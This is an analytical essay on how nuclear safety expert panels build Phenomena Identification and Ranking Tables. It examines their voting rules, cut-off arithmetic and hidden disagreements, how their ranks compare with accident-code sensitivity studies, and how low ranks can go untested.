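The gas-cooled panel's definition of knowledge covers understanding, data and tools. Its members rated knowledge of how air circulates around the outside of the reactor vessel, which affects where hot spots form after the coolant stops flowing, as "low". They gave this rating because they lacked data from a realistic rig, existing codes predicted local hot spots poorly, and they had no codes for part of the heat transfer. The rating alone doesn't show whether to build a rig or improve a code, so anyone making that choice has to read the panel's reasons.

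Two further problems came up when this panel discussed accidents in which the pumped flow of helium stops. The first concerned how well heat travels through the core. This hardly affects the outcome if the helium stays under pressure, so some members rated their knowledge of it "high" in that case. They gave the same property a lower rating for accidents in which the pressure is lost, where it largely determines how hot the fuel gets. Their knowledge of graphite was the same in both cases, but they were rating whether it was good enough for the purpose. This brings importance back into the knowledge rating, which was meant to exclude it.

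The second problem was that the reactor's design was not settled. Some members lowered their knowledge ratings for this reason, while others ignored it because they did not expect the missing details to change what research was needed. On how radiation changes the graphite, and with it the flow of coolant, one comment was that nobody knew which graphite the reactor would use, and another was that a new graphite would probably behave like the old ones. Experiments can reduce uncertainty about how graphite behaves, but not about which graphite the designers will choose.

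The Fukushima project had a narrower purpose. In the previous year, its engineers had compared accident codes with measurements from the plants and listed improvements the codes needed. *Phenomena Identification and Ranking Tables (PIRT) for Fukushima-daiichi Accident* explains that they then drew up the table to check that list more objectively. They considered whether a code already modelled a phenomenon separately from how well experts understood it, which avoids some of the confusion in the gas-cooled tables. However, they divided the plant into subsystems along the lines of one of the codes, MAAP. This makes it easier to turn a rating into a change to the code, but a panel that follows the code's compartments may be less likely to think of something the code leaves out.

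The project also had to combine ratings for four phases of the accident into one, and it reported the maximum for both importance and knowledge. Taking the maximum is cautious for importance, because a phenomenon that matters in any phase stays on the list. It is cautious for knowledge only if higher scores mean less knowledge. If higher scores mean more knowledge, a phenomenon that experts understood well in one phase and badly in the other three would appear well understood.

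The direction of a scale can mislead readers in other tables too. Gol-Mohamad and his co-authors marked decay heat, which is well understood, as "low" in their uncertainty column. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that a high rank means sufficient knowledge. A reader who applied that convention to the uncertainty column would conclude that decay heat urgently needed research. Readers could also make this mistake when comparing their table with the gas-cooled one, in which "low" means that experts know little.

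### How the 2001 panel voted

Earlier panels typically had six to eight members, who talked until they agreed on one rank for each phenomenon. A member who still disagreed could have an exception recorded. The high-burnup panel had 22 members from reactor manufacturers, power companies, universities and research institutes in several countries. It decided that debating every rank to a conclusion was not feasible, so it voted and published the number of votes for each rating.

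The figure of merit was whether the cladding would break into fragments, which the panel judged by the cladding's peak temperature and how much of it had oxidized. One working group covered computer analysis and the other experiments. Each produced two tables, and the four tables have 263 entries in total. Like other panels, this one interpreted "phenomenon" broadly. The experimenters even voted on the length of the test specimen and whether it should contain fuel.

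The analysts rated an item "high" if a code's result was sensitive to it. The experimenters imagined running a particular kind of test and rated the item's importance in it as high, medium or low. The same item can get very different ratings depending on the question. All seven analysts who voted on the oxide already on the cladding before the accident rated it low for the analysis of the whole plant, but all six who voted on it for the analysis of a single rod rated it high. The panel's example of a result was the peak cladding temperature for the plant analysis and the strain in the cladding for the rod analysis. Although the panel nominally had one figure of merit, its members were in effect using several.

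Members voted only where they had a firm opinion, usually from direct experience, although they could also draw on work in a related field. This rule kept a specialist in metals from guessing about steam flow, but it meant that few people decided each rating. No entry received more than nine votes on importance, and most received between four and seven. The rule also selects for confident experts, who are not necessarily correct. A member who knew enough to doubt the usual view, but not enough to hold a firm opinion, would not have voted.

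The panel treated an absence of votes differently when it asked whether its importance ratings would still hold at a burnup of 75 gigawatt-days per tonne instead of 62. It recorded "no change" whenever nobody voted for a change. It recorded a change for only five of the 177 entries in the first three tables. Yet Boyack and colleagues say very little data existed about fuel near the higher burnup. The "no change" entries may reflect a belief that the ratings would hold, or just a lack of firm opinions.

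### From votes to a yes or no

To combine the votes, the panel calculated two ratios. If H, M and L are the numbers of high, medium and low votes, the importance ratio is

IR = 100 × (H + M/2) ÷ (H + M + L).

If K, P and U are the numbers of votes for known, partially known and unknown, the knowledge ratio is

KR = 100 × (K + P/2) ÷ (K + P + U).

Each high or known vote counts as 100, each medium or partially known vote as 50, and each low or unknown vote as 0, and the ratio is the average of these values. The panel flagged a phenomenon for further consideration if its importance ratio was above 75 and its knowledge ratio was below 75. Boyack and colleagues call these cut-offs arbitrary but believe the result conveys the panel's views adequately.

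Suppose eight members vote on importance, four for high and four for medium. The average is (4 × 100 + 4 × 50) ÷ 8 = 75. This is not above 75, so the phenomenon fails. If one member changes from medium to high, the average becomes (5 × 100 + 3 × 50) ÷ 8 = 81.25, and it passes.

A little algebra shows what the rule demands. An importance ratio above 75 is the same as

H > M + 3L.

A phenomenon passes only if its high votes outnumber its medium votes plus three times its low votes. If three of four members vote high and the other votes low, the ratio is exactly 75 and the phenomenon fails. For knowledge, the condition becomes K < P + 3U, so one vote for "unknown" can outweigh two for "known".

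The panel defined "known" as anything from 75 to 100 per cent, but the formula counts it as 100. Counting each rating as the middle of its range would give values of 87.5, 50 and 12.5, and would have changed some results. For example, all seven voters rated measuring the cladding temperature during a test of a whole fuel rod as highly important. On knowledge, four voted for known and three for partially known, which gives a ratio of 79, so the panel did not flag it. With the middle values, the same votes average 71, and the panel would have flagged it.

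### How much one voter can change

When one voter moves from medium to high, the importance ratio rises by 50 points divided by the number of voters. The rise is about 2 points with 22 voters, but 12.5 with four. Boyack and colleagues warn about this in their table on separate-effect tests, which examine one or a few processes under closely controlled conditions. Often only a few members voted on an entry in that table.

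Only two members voted on the structure that the cladding metal takes on as it cools, which was the smallest vote. Both rated the measurement as highly important and the subject as partially known. This gave an importance ratio of 100 and a knowledge ratio of 50, and the panel flagged the subject. The ratios would have been the same if all 22 members had voted this way.

When few experts vote, the result also depends on who happens to have a firm opinion. Suppose that 60 per cent of all qualified experts would rate a phenomenon high and 40 per cent medium. If they all voted, the ratio would be 80 and the phenomenon would pass. If only four of them voted, picked at random, at least three would have to choose high for it to pass, and the chance of that is about 48 per cent. With seven voters, at least four would have to choose high, and the chance rises to about 71 per cent.

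Boyack and colleagues also warn about near misses. They say that more than ten entries in the separate-effects table met one criterion but had a ratio of exactly 75 on the other. The printed votes show eleven. A ratio of exactly 75 is common when four people vote, because two votes for the top rating and two for the middle one produce it.

The table below shows how many entries meet the panel's criteria as written, and how many would if a ratio of exactly 75 also qualified.

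| Table | Entries | Meet the panel's criteria | Would meet them if exactly 75 counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant analysis | 62 | 13 | 13 |
| Tests of whole fuel rods | 51 | 5 | 6 |
| Fuel rod analysis | 64 | 18 | 18 |
| Separate-effect tests | 86 | 25 | 37 |

Changing the cutoff from "above 75" to "at least 75" would add only one entry to the first three tables, the original thickness of the cladding wall, but it would add twelve experiments to the list of separate-effect tests, lengthening it by almost half. There is no physical reason to prefer one cutoff to the other, so these experiments missed the list because of how the panel worded its rule.

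The panel did not apply the rule perfectly, either. The temperature at which to test the strength of cooled cladding had an importance ratio of exactly 75, but the report's discussion includes it among the flagged items. The discussion also includes the place where a rod bursts, which had a knowledge ratio of 83, though the summary correctly leaves it out. Boyack and colleagues advise anyone using the results to look at entries close to the cut-offs and read the reasons for the votes. This is sensible, but a reader who does so has to redo part of the panel's work.

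### What a single letter hides

Most PIRTs publish one letter for each phenomenon, which can hide a lot of disagreement among panelists. The entries below, from the 2001 votes, all have an importance ratio of 50, which most readers would read as "medium".

| Entry | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions of pellet and cladding, for plant analysis | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Measuring strain during a test of a whole rod | 2 | 3 | 2 |
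| Cracks in the fuel, when choosing a specimen for one separate-effect test | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The voters all agreed about the dimensions, but their ratings for measuring strain covered the whole scale. None of them rated the cracks "medium", so giving that as the panel's rating would hide a dispute that an experiment might settle.

The two working groups differed greatly in how often their members agreed. An entry counts as unanimous here if everyone who voted on its importance gave the same rating.

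| Table | Working group | Entries | Unanimous | With both high and low votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant analysis | Analysts | 62 | 49 | 1 |
| Fuel rod analysis | Analysts | 64 | 45 | 6 |
| Tests of whole fuel rods | Experimenters | 51 | 10 | 12 |
| Separate-effect tests | Experimenters | 86 | 20 | 31 |

The analysts were unanimous on 75 per cent of their entries and the experimenters on 22 per cent. Group size does not explain the difference, because small groups reach unanimity more easily and the votes with the fewest people were among the experimenters. The analysts may have had an easier question, because anyone who has run the code knows whether its output is sensitive to a parameter. They may also have settled each answer in discussion before voting. In the plant table they were unanimous about knowledge for 54 of the 62 entries, often with all seven votes on the middle rating.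 Seven people judging separately would probably not have agreed so often on such a vague scale. The votes are only weak evidence that the analysts had reached the same view independently, and they are not enough to establish which explanation is right.

The gas-cooled panel combined its members' ratings into an average letter and put an asterisk beside it where the result was close. In its table for normal operation, more than half the phenomena have an asterisk on at least one of their two letters. Seven have a "low" with an asterisk for knowledge, including the share of the helium that slips past the fuel without cooling it. Members' comments on this phenomenon range from saying that the ability to model it was poor to saying that existing knowledge was adequate.

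The asterisks that mark close calls are easily lost. In the table, the flow of hot gas below the core and the modelling of how fuel particles fail are both rated high in importance and low in knowledge, with the knowledge ratings marked as close calls. The accompanying discussion gives the same ratings but leaves out that they were close, so a research manager who read only the discussion would think the panel's view was settled.

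The panel also published its members' individual charts, so readers can see where members disagreed behind each letter. There are nine charts for normal operation, one of which two members filled in together, but only four for the failure of a molten-salt heat exchanger. As in 2001, a letter may represent most of the panel or a small part of it, and the letter alone doesn't show which.

### Voting compared with consensus

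Voting has clear advantages for a large panel because it is quick, lets specialists abstain on subjects they don't know, and records dissent. If the 2001 panel had published only one agreed letter for each entry, readers could not have calculated how close the decisions were or how few people had made them.

But panel members can vote without explaining their reasons to one another. Boyack and colleagues say that members sometimes gave contradictory reasons for their ratings and that the panel didn't have time to explore these differences right away. The panel returned to them only for phenomena that might attract a lot of money or effort. This saved time, but if a contradiction led the panel to rate an important phenomenon too low, that phenomenon would not have become a candidate for spending, and the panel would have had no reason to revisit it.

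The way the panel recorded its reasons also weakened them. Members often gave their reasons aloud while the facilitator was pressing them to finish the agenda, and someone then had to extract them from a transcript. Boyack and colleagues found this workable but difficult. They add that the panel, because of its size, spent too little time reaching a shared understanding of some of the reasons. A consensus panel of seven, by contrast, has to argue about a disputed rank until someone changes their mind or asks for an exception, and it may discover that two members were using the same word for different things. The Savannah River panels found their misunderstanding about the rating scale this way.

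The 2001 panel tried to combine some benefits of both methods. It did most of its voting during meetings. Boyack and colleagues consider written ballots less effective because members who vote by post cannot hear and answer each other's arguments. They also strongly recommend small working groups for any later panel of this size, because these groups gave specialists a better chance to express their opinions.

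Voting in a meeting should help a panel produce the best rating it can, at least when the arguments are good, because members hear them before they vote. But it is a poor way to measure how far experts agree, because a junior member may follow senior colleagues without being persuaded.

The gas-cooled panel came closer to serving both aims. Its members typically filled in their own charts before the discussion, and some changed their ratings afterwards. A panel would need to publish its ratings from before and after a discussion to show what the discussion achieved. Readers could then distinguish a change that followed a new fact from a general drift towards the majority. Some members of the gas-cooled panel also missed one or more of its three meetings, and two experts on the physics of the chain reaction joined only for the last, so they missed the earlier discussions of what the phenomena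 meant.

The Fukushima project's engineers finished a preliminary table by July 2012, then improved it in eight review meetings with a committee of the Atomic Energy Society of Japan between August and October. This gave reviewers far more time to question ratings than a show of hands would have. But the single table that resulted does not show which ratings the committee changed or how strongly its members disagreed.

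### From a flagged phenomenon to an experiment

Based on the 2001 votes, 61 of the 263 entries meet the criteria. Boyack and colleagues describe these only as candidates for additional consideration, and there are several reasons not to read them as a list of 61 experiments.

Some of the flags concern the same gap in knowledge. In the table for plant analysis, five of the thirteen flags are for coolant temperature, coolant flow, the proportions of steam by mass and by volume, and sideways flow around blocked channels. The panel's reason for all five was that they determine the cladding temperature and that mixtures of steam and water are hard to predict. One good series of experiments on such mixtures might address several of the flags. The panel considered rating linked phenomena together but decided to rate each one separately. This made voting simpler, but it also means that a subject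 gets more flags if the panel divided it more finely.

Other flags are conditional on a test being run. The experimenters first voted on which kinds of separate-effect test would be most valuable, and put tests of oxidation and sudden cooling at the top. They then rated the details of all six kinds. A high rating for the alloy in one of the less valuable tests means that the choice of alloy would matter if someone ran that test, not that anyone should run it.

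A phenomenon that the rule leaves out may still be essential to an experiment. For example, all seven voters rated the time a rod spends at high temperature as known and highly important. Experimenters don't need to study it, but they must control it carefully because a mistake would spoil the test.

Poor knowledge of a phenomenon does not always call for research. Boyack and colleagues point out that when safety analysts have only partial knowledge, they often assume a value at the pessimistic end of the plausible range. If the reactor still passes, a better measurement would not change the safety decision. The ratings do not show which phenomena analysts can handle this way.

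Views about probability also seem to have influenced some importance ratings. Boyack and colleagues noticed that members apparently sometimes considered a process's low probability when they voted on its importance. They recommend that future panels address frequency explicitly. The likelihood of an accident also affected some of the gas-cooled panel's judgements about importance. A "low" in these tables can therefore mean that a phenomenon would do little harm or that it would hardly ever happen. The difference matters when choosing experiments, because a rare process that could break up the core may deserve a test, unlike a harmless one.

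The 2007 panels used a simpler rule, treating a phenomenon as most significant if its importance was high and its knowledge rating was medium or low. This avoids calculating the ratios, but for phenomena of high importance, the result depends on whether knowledge is rated "medium" or "high". Members disagreed at that boundary about whether to rate how much they knew or whether they knew enough.

Neither rule accounts for cost. The 2001 panel knew that tests of whole fuel rods under accident conditions come closest to the real event, but are too expensive to make up a whole research programme. It therefore wanted to combine them with cheaper separate-effect tests and with calculations to connect the tests to a power station. The votes could help decide what each test should measure, but the NRC still had to decide how many tests of each kind to fund.

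## Checking expert ranks against computer calculations

Analysts can compare a panel's ranks with an accident code's output as soon as they have both, whereas a test rig can take years to build. Wilson and Boyack's version of the PIRT process uses such calculations to confirm the ranks. *A practical sensitivity analysis method for ranking sources of uncertainty* (Hoseyni, Hoseyni and colleagues, 2016) describes the same use. But the comparison is a useful check only if it can also provide evidence against the ranks, and when a code and a panel disagree, it is often unclear which is wrong.

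### How a sensitivity study ranks inputs

An accident code turns inputs, such as the initial power of the core, into results, such as the peak cladding temperature. To find out which inputs matter, an analyst gives each uncertain input a range and a probability distribution. The analyst then runs the code many times, drawing new random values for these inputs each time, and works out how much of the variation in the calculated temperature each input causes.

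A common measure is the first-order index. For an input X and a result Y, it is

S = Var(E[Y | X]) ÷ Var(Y).

Here E[Y | X] is the average result when the analyst holds X at one value and lets everything else vary. The index is the variance of that average as X changes, divided by the total variance of the result. An index of 0.6 means that learning the true value of X would, on average, remove 60 per cent of the variance.

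Suppose Y = 3A + B, where A and B are independent and have standard deviations of 1 and 4. A contributes 3² × 1² = 9 to the variance of Y, and B contributes 4² = 16. The total is 25, so the index is 9/25 (0.36) for A and 16/25 (0.64) for B. But a one-unit increase in A raises Y by three, while the same increase in B raises it by only one. An engineer could reasonably rank A first, taking importance to mean effect per unit, or B first, taking it to mean share of the uncertainty.

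Effect per unit is a local measure because it describes the slope at one point. Dakota's *Sensitivity Analysis*, part of the manual for a software toolkit from Sandia National Laboratories, warns that the slope may not fully describe how inputs affect the response if the response is strongly curved or the inputs have wide ranges. For example, if Y = X², the slope at X = 0 is zero even though X completely determines Y.

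The first-order index can also miss inputs that matter only in combination. If Y = A × B, and A and B are independent and average zero, each has an index of zero, because holding one of them fixed leaves the average result at zero. Analysts therefore also calculate indices for pairs of inputs. *Advanced methodology for uncertainty propagation in computer experiments* (2018) reports a study of a medium-sized pipe break in which one input accounted for 59 per cent of the variance and the next two for 8 per cent each. A panel that rates inputs on a three-letter scale cannot express the size of that gap. The first-order indices of the eleven main inputs added up to 85 per cent, and interactions among three of them contributed about 4 per cent more.

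### Ranking by the code

Some analysts use a computer code to produce the ranking itself. Yurko and Buongiorno proposed their quantitative PIRT because newer safety codes were to have uncertainty analysis built in. That analysis must focus on the processes that dominate the code's result, which may differ from those that experts consider dominant in a real accident.

A year later, Buongiorno and Yurko set out the procedure in *Quantitative Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table (QPIRT) for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification*. They first evaluated the code's governing equations with every parameter at its nominal value to find the dominant phenomena quickly. They then examined the code's formulas for those phenomena and picked out the parameters that could contribute to the uncertainty. A statistical screening removed parameters with little influence before the computationally demanding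 calculations began. They demonstrated the method with the code RELAP5 on an accident in which the steam generators lose all their main feedwater.

The quick first step saves many code runs, but it could discard a phenomenon that is important only when some parameter is far from its nominal value. Since the aim is to choose parameters for a particular code, a difference from an expert table would not by itself show that the experts were wrong about the plant.

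Others have ranked inputs by computation alone, with no expert ranks for comparison. Shan, Gou and Xiong (2020), in *Parameter importance ranking for SBLOCA of CPR1000 with moment-independent sensitivity analysis*, ranked 54 inputs for a small pipe break in a Chinese pressurized water reactor. Their measure uses the whole distribution of the result, not only its variance. They then converted the ranks into Savage scores, which spread out the top of a list and compress the bottom. The input ranked i out of n scores 1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/n. With 54 inputs, the first scores about 4.58 and the second 3.58, while the 27th and 28th differ by less than 0.04. These scores would also suit a comparison of experts with a code, because a disagreement about first place matters more than one about the middle of the list.

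Computed ranks can also inform expert ranks. *Application of Sampling Based Sensitivity Analysis* concerns a large break in a plant with passive safety systems, and its figure of merit is how much mass and energy escapes through the break. The analysts ran the code WCOBRA/TRAC with sampled inputs and found that nine inputs had a significant effect, including initial core power, decay heat and the resistance of the break. They offer this as a quantitative basis for the ratings in a PIRT. That is a reasonable way to inform a panel, but if the panel uses these results in its ratings, a later comparison of its table with the same code would largely compare the code with itself.

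### A computed ranking for the LOFT reactor

Pourgol-Mohammad and Hoseyni (2014), in *Importance Analysis for Uncertain Thermal-Hydraulics Transient Computations*, set out to "quantitatively confirm" a PIRT. They used RELAP5 to simulate a large pipe break in LOFT, the small test reactor. In 100 runs with randomly drawn inputs, the cladding temperature peaked once during blowdown and again during refill. The two peaks averaged almost the same, about 1,106 K (833 °C), but the second varied more, with a standard deviation of 76 K, compared with 51 K for the first.

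They divided this uncertainty among ten inputs by changing one input at a time by multiples of its standard deviation, rerunning the code, and comparing the change in temperature with the overall spread. The table below gives the range they assumed for each input and its share of the total importance.

| Input | Assumed range around the nominal value | First peak (%) | Second peak (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
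| Gap between pellet and cladding | ±20% | 33.7 | 24.2 |
| Peaking factor (how unevenly power is spread along the core) | ±5% | 29.6 | 5.7 |
| Heat conductivity of the fuel | ±10%, or ±20% in very hot fuel | 16.5 | 16.5 |
| Initial core power | ±2.4% | 11.5 | 13.6 |
| Flow coefficient of the break | −30% to +15% | 5.3 | 7.1 |
| Pressurizer pressure | ±0.7% | 2.8 | 14.5 |
| Pressurizer water level | −6% to +4% | 0.7 | 12.7 |
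| Accumulator water level | ±1% | 0 | 3.6 |
| Accumulator pressure | ±4% | 0 | 1.3 |
| Temperature of the emergency water | ±6 K | 0 | 1.0 |

Some of the results are what an engineer would expect, such as the accumulators having no effect on the first peak because they have not yet begun to empty. It is harder to explain why changing the pressurizer's pressure by less than 1 per cent matters more for the second peak than changing the peaking factor by 5 per cent, and Pourgol-Mohammad and Hoseyni give no physical reason. They do mention that the temperature did not always change in proportion to the input, and they leave a mathematical proof of their measure to later work.

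The top two inputs, the gap and the peaking factor, show the same ambiguity as A and B. The gap ranks first for the initial peak, and Pourgol-Mohammad and Hoseyni conclude that anyone paying to reduce uncertainty should start there. But they let the gap vary four times as much as the peaking factor, which has about 3.5 times the gap's effect per percentage point of change. An analyst who thought the gap was known to within 10 per cent would rank the peaking factor first. If the temperature responds in proportion, the gap's share would fall to about 20 per cent, and the peaking factor's would be 36 per cent.

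Pourgol-Mohammad and Hoseyni print no expert ranks for these ten inputs, so they give no count of matches. A rough comparison is still possible with the AHP table that Pourgol-Mohammad and his earlier co-authors drew up for a LOFT test. In that table, stored energy has most of the fuel rod's weight in both phases, but less in the refill than in the blowdown. Among the ten inputs, the gap, the peaking factor, the conductivity and the initial power largely determine how much heat the fuel holds and how fast it escapes. Together these four account for 91 per cent of the importance for the first peak and 60 per cent for the second. Stored heat therefore comes first under both methods, with a smaller lead in the later stage. The numbers measure different things, though, because the weights compare phenomena within the fuel rod and the percentages compare inputs across the whole plant.

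The ten inputs also leave out much of what the experts worried about. None of them directly represents steam binding, emergency water bypassing the core, or heat transfer through a steam blanket, which the experts had marked as highly uncertain. Six of the ten are conditions of the emergency water or of the plant before the accident, which are easy to change in a code's input file.

### A direct comparison with the CSAU table

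In *Quantifying Phenomenological Importance in Best-Estimate Plus Uncertainty Analyses*, Martin (2011) calculated how much each uncertain element influenced the results of a sample problem that AREVA had used to develop its method for large-break LOCAs. He presented the calculated importance beside the expert ranks in the original CSAU table. The experts had ranked the phenomena more than twenty years earlier, so his calculations could not have influenced them. Martin's abstract describes such an analysis as a way to validate the engineering judgements behind a method, but it does not report how many of those judgements the calculations supported.

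Even a high number of matches would be limited evidence for the expert ranks because of how AREVA chooses inputs. Seeberger, Pauli and colleagues explain in *Statistical Large-Break LOCA analysis for PWRs with combined ECC injection* that the company identifies parameters for the phenomena that its PIRT ranks high. If the sample problem followed the same procedure, a phenomenon ranked low would have had no parameter to vary, so the calculations could not have shown it to be important.

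Suppose a panel ranks 10 of 40 phenomena high and the other 30 low, and that 8 of the high-ranked phenomena and 4 of the low-ranked ones are important. An analyst who varies only the 10 high-ranked phenomena will find that 80 per cent of the high ranks were correct. But the panel missed 4 of the 12 important phenomena, or a third. To find any of those 4, the analyst would have to vary at least a sample of the low-ranked phenomena as well.

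Martin's abstract and the calculations for LOFT and the Chinese reactor therefore don't show how often experts and codes agree. That figure would also mean little unless the experts and the analyst had answered the same question. Pourgol-Mohammad and Hoseyni say that, loosely speaking, a phenomenon's physical importance affects the average of the result, while its uncertainty importance affects the variance. A panel and a sensitivity study can therefore rank decay heat differently and both be correct.

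### What a mismatch proves

If a panel rates a phenomenon high as a source of uncertainty in the peak temperature, but a sensitivity study attributes only 2 per cent of the variance to it, the panel may have made a mistake. Sensitivity studies are useful for finding such mistakes because experts find it hard to work out in their heads how dozens of processes combine, especially when some cancel each other out. But other explanations need to be ruled out first.

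Chance can make an unimportant input look important. If an analyst estimates importance from correlations in 100 runs, an input with no effect still has about a 5 per cent chance of showing a correlation of 0.2 or more in either direction, which would appear to explain at least 4 per cent of the variance. Among 54 such inputs, two or three would probably reach that level. More runs make the estimates more precise. When a code is too slow for that, analysts often replace it with a fast statistical approximation, which Pourgol-Mohammad and Hoseyni point out can itself be a source of uncertainty.

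The assumed ranges may also be wrong. In the example of Y = 3A + B, B ranks first only while its standard deviation is above 3. If better data cut that standard deviation from 4 to 2, A would account for 9/13 of the variance, or 69 per cent, although the physics had not changed. Pourgol-Mohammad and Hoseyni set wide ranges where they had little information and narrow ones where they had more. Their computed ranking therefore depends partly on their judgement of how much is known, much as a panel's ranking does, and an analyst who is overconfident about an input will make it look less important than it is.

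Even when experts agree on an input's range, its calculated rank can depend on what else they say about it. *Second-level global sensitivity analysis of numerical simulators* (2022), whose main application is a severe accident in a sodium-cooled reactor, includes an example with three experts who agree on the range. One claims to know nothing more, another adds that the most likely value is 0.4, and the third gives a mean and a standard deviation. If the analyst assumes as little as possible beyond what each expert said, the three statements lead to different distributions. For a range from 0 to 1, the first expert's flat distribution has a variance of about 0.083, while the second's triangular one has about half that, 0.042. That difference could easily move an input down the ranking. The paper's method measures how much such differences affect the result.

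An analyst can test this by changing the distributions and repeating the calculation. *An information geometry approach for robustness analysis in uncertainty quantification* (2020) does this for seven inputs to CATHARE2, a French accident code, in a medium-sized break. The calculated quantity is a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the peak cladding temperature. If a modest change to an input's distribution can remove a disagreement with the panel, that disagreement is weak evidence against the panel.

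The code may also be wrong. *Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analysis for a Nuclear Power Plant* (Reventos, Glaeser and colleagues, 2011) reports an exercise in which thirteen participants from ten countries calculated the same large pipe break at Zion, a closed nuclear power station in Illinois. The coordinator gave everyone the same description of the plant and fixed details such as the changes in pump speeds and containment building pressure over time. The participants used six codes, and four participants used versions of RELAP5. Their cladding temperature curves still differed noticeably, most of all in when the core had fully cooled.

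Part of the difference came from how participants divided the reactor vessel into cells, whether they modelled it in one dimension or three, and whether they let water flow sideways between parts of the core. Reventos and colleagues add that the spread also depended strongly on how closely each participant followed the recommended procedures. A computed ranking could therefore change with the code, the plant model or the person who built the model. Zion never had this accident, so nobody can say which participant's calculation was the most accurate.

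Careful statistical analysis does not solve this problem, as Lin and Dinh (2020) explain in *Predictive Capability Maturity Quantification using Bayesian Network*. Developers usually base their models on small rigs and on tests of separate effects. If a model scales poorly or poorly captures the interactions between processes, the calculated uncertainties can be misleading even if the sampling is done well. Lin and Dinh also object that CSAU leaves subjective judgements, such as the ranking of phenomena and the choice of applicable data, largely implicit. A sensitivity study requires further judgements about ranges and distributions.

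Applying several statistical techniques to the same code does not test the code either. Angelucci and Paci (2024), in *Cross-Comparison of Different Techniques for Sensitivity Analysis in Severe Accidents*, applied several to an accident in which a power station loses all its electricity. The techniques agreed that the amount of radioactive iodine released depended most on how much iodine had collected in the gap inside the fuel rods at the start. This agreement is good evidence about how the model behaves, but Angelucci and Paci still concluded that experts need to check whether such results make physical sense. The study of a medium-sized break in which one input dominated also reported a finding that its analysts could not yet interpret physically. Since experts have to assess the code's results in these cases, it would be odd to use those results as the final test of expert rankings.

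A match between a panel's ranks and a code's calculations is weaker evidence than it looks. Slides from Idaho National Laboratory note that PIRT panels typically use some simulation as well as expert opinion. A panel that learned about an accident from a code, as one of the Savannah River panels did, may repeat the code's mistakes, and the code's results will then appear to confirm its ranks. A fairer test would be to have the panel record its ranks before seeing any calculations, and then compare those ranks with results from several codes.

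### Processes missing from the code

A sensitivity study cannot find a process that the code does not contain. Suppose the real result is Y = 3A + B + 5C, where C is independent of the others and has a standard deviation of 1. The variance is 9 + 16 + 25 = 50, and C accounts for half of it. If the programmers left C out, the study will again give A 36 per cent and B 64 per cent. These shares add up to 100 per cent, so the output gives no sign that C is missing, however many times the code is run.

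The same happens to a process that the code models but the analyst holds fixed. In the Zion exercise, for example, the containment pressure followed a prescribed curve, so it could not contribute to the calculated uncertainty unless a participant varied that curve.

A panel can do better here because its members may know about a process from experiments, other plants or basic physics, as the CSAU team knew about the dissolved gas that its code left out. If the gas had mattered a great deal and the panel had ranked it high, this correct judgement would have counted as an error in a comparison with the code. If both the panel and the code miss a process, they will agree, and only measurements can show that they are wrong.

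## Whether the rankings bias which phenomena get tested

Research managers often use a panel's ranks to decide what to measure, so an error in the ranks could lead them to skip the measurements that would have corrected it.

The objection is that low rankings can be self-reinforcing. After a panel ranks the phenomena in an accident, funders spend most of their research money on those with high ranks. Nobody tests the low-ranked ones, so if some of them matter, no result shows it. The next panel then finds little evidence about them and ranks them low again.

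### An example with 100 phenomena

Suppose 20 of the 100 phenomena in an accident are important. A panel ranks 24 phenomena high, including 16 of the important ones, and ranks the other 76 low.

| | Matter | Do not matter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked high | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Ranked low | 4 | 72 | 76 |

The panel gave a high rank to 16 of the 20 important phenomena, or 80 per cent. If a laboratory tests only the 24 that the panel ranked high, and its tests always give the right answer, it will confirm that 16 are important and find that 8 are not. The panel will then seem to have missed nothing, because every phenomenon shown to be important will be one that it ranked high. Further tests of the same 24 could never reveal the 4 it missed.

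These tests correct ranks that were too high but not ranks that were too low, which could make later panels worse. Suppose the next panel reacts to the 8 false alarms by ranking only 16 phenomena high, of which 14 matter. Tests will confirm 88 per cent of its high ranks, compared with 67 per cent of the first panel's. It will look better than the first panel, although it caught only 70 per cent of the important phenomena.

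To find the misses, the laboratory has to test some phenomena with low ranks. If it picks 10 of the 76 at random, the chance that all four misses are among the 66 it leaves out is

(66 × 65 × 64 × 63) ÷ (76 × 75 × 74 × 73) ≈ 0.56.

If four of the 76 phenomena are misses, testing ten at random has about a 44 per cent chance of finding at least one. Finding one would be a useful warning, because one miss in ten tests suggests that there are several more among the other 66 phenomena. If the tests found none, that would be weak reassurance, since this would happen about 56 per cent of the time even with four misses.

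### How closely money follows the ranks

Some research programmes use the ranks directly. *Elaboration of a Phenomena Identification Ranking Table (PIRT)* describes a European project on keeping a molten core inside the reactor vessel. The project drew up its table mainly to set priorities for its own work on computer codes.

*Study of a methodology of identifying important research problems* (2014), part of a project for Japan's nuclear regulator, proposed the PIRT as a general way to choose research topics. The proposal was meant to close the gap between what universities study and what industry needs, and the paper calls the PIRT process "highly objective". More than ten experts from industry and more than ten from research institutions applied the process to ultrasonic and eddy-current inspection, which use sound waves and induced electric currents to find cracks in metal.

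The proposal sorts research topics into six priorities. Among topics that experts know little about, those of high importance get priority 1 and those of low importance get priority 4. Any topic they know well gets priority 6, however important it is. If the experts are not confident in their ratings, the topic drops by one priority.

The last two rules could strengthen the feedback. Experts who wrongly believe they understand a phenomenon will put it last, and nobody will run the test that would prove them wrong. The rule about confidence moves a topic down the list when the experts admit they might be mistaken, which is when they could learn most from a test. According to the proposal, some people would give top priority to poorly understood topics even if they seemed less important. The proposal does not take this approach because the study concerned the accuracy of inspections rather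 than something directly relevant to safety, such as a safety code. That is a fair reason for an inspection programme, but it also suggests that regulators should not copy the rules unchanged when choosing safety experiments.

A ranking can also influence spending without a formal rule. In an exercise that was not a PIRT, senior NRC managers used AHP to rank the 14 parts of the agency's research programme by safety significance, regulatory policy and success. There was no evidence that the results had led to significant changes, but one official, Dr Larkins, worried they might "de facto influence future decisions".

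### What the NRC did with the 2001 tables

*Implications From the Phenomenon Identification and Ranking Tables (PIRTs)*, published by the NRC in September 2001, is the fullest account of how a regulator used a PIRT. Its author, Ralph Meyer of the NRC's research office, had also assisted at the high-burnup panel's meetings. The panel met eight times between August 1999 and October 2000 and covered three accidents: a LOCA, the sudden ejection of a control rod, and power oscillations in a boiling water reactor that fails to shut down. Because it was not an official advisory committee, it could not legally advise the NRC as a group, and its reports contain no conclusions. Meyer drew the conclusions himself from the ratings, the members' reasons, transcripts and notes. The NRC's spending therefore depended on both the ranks and his interpretation of them.

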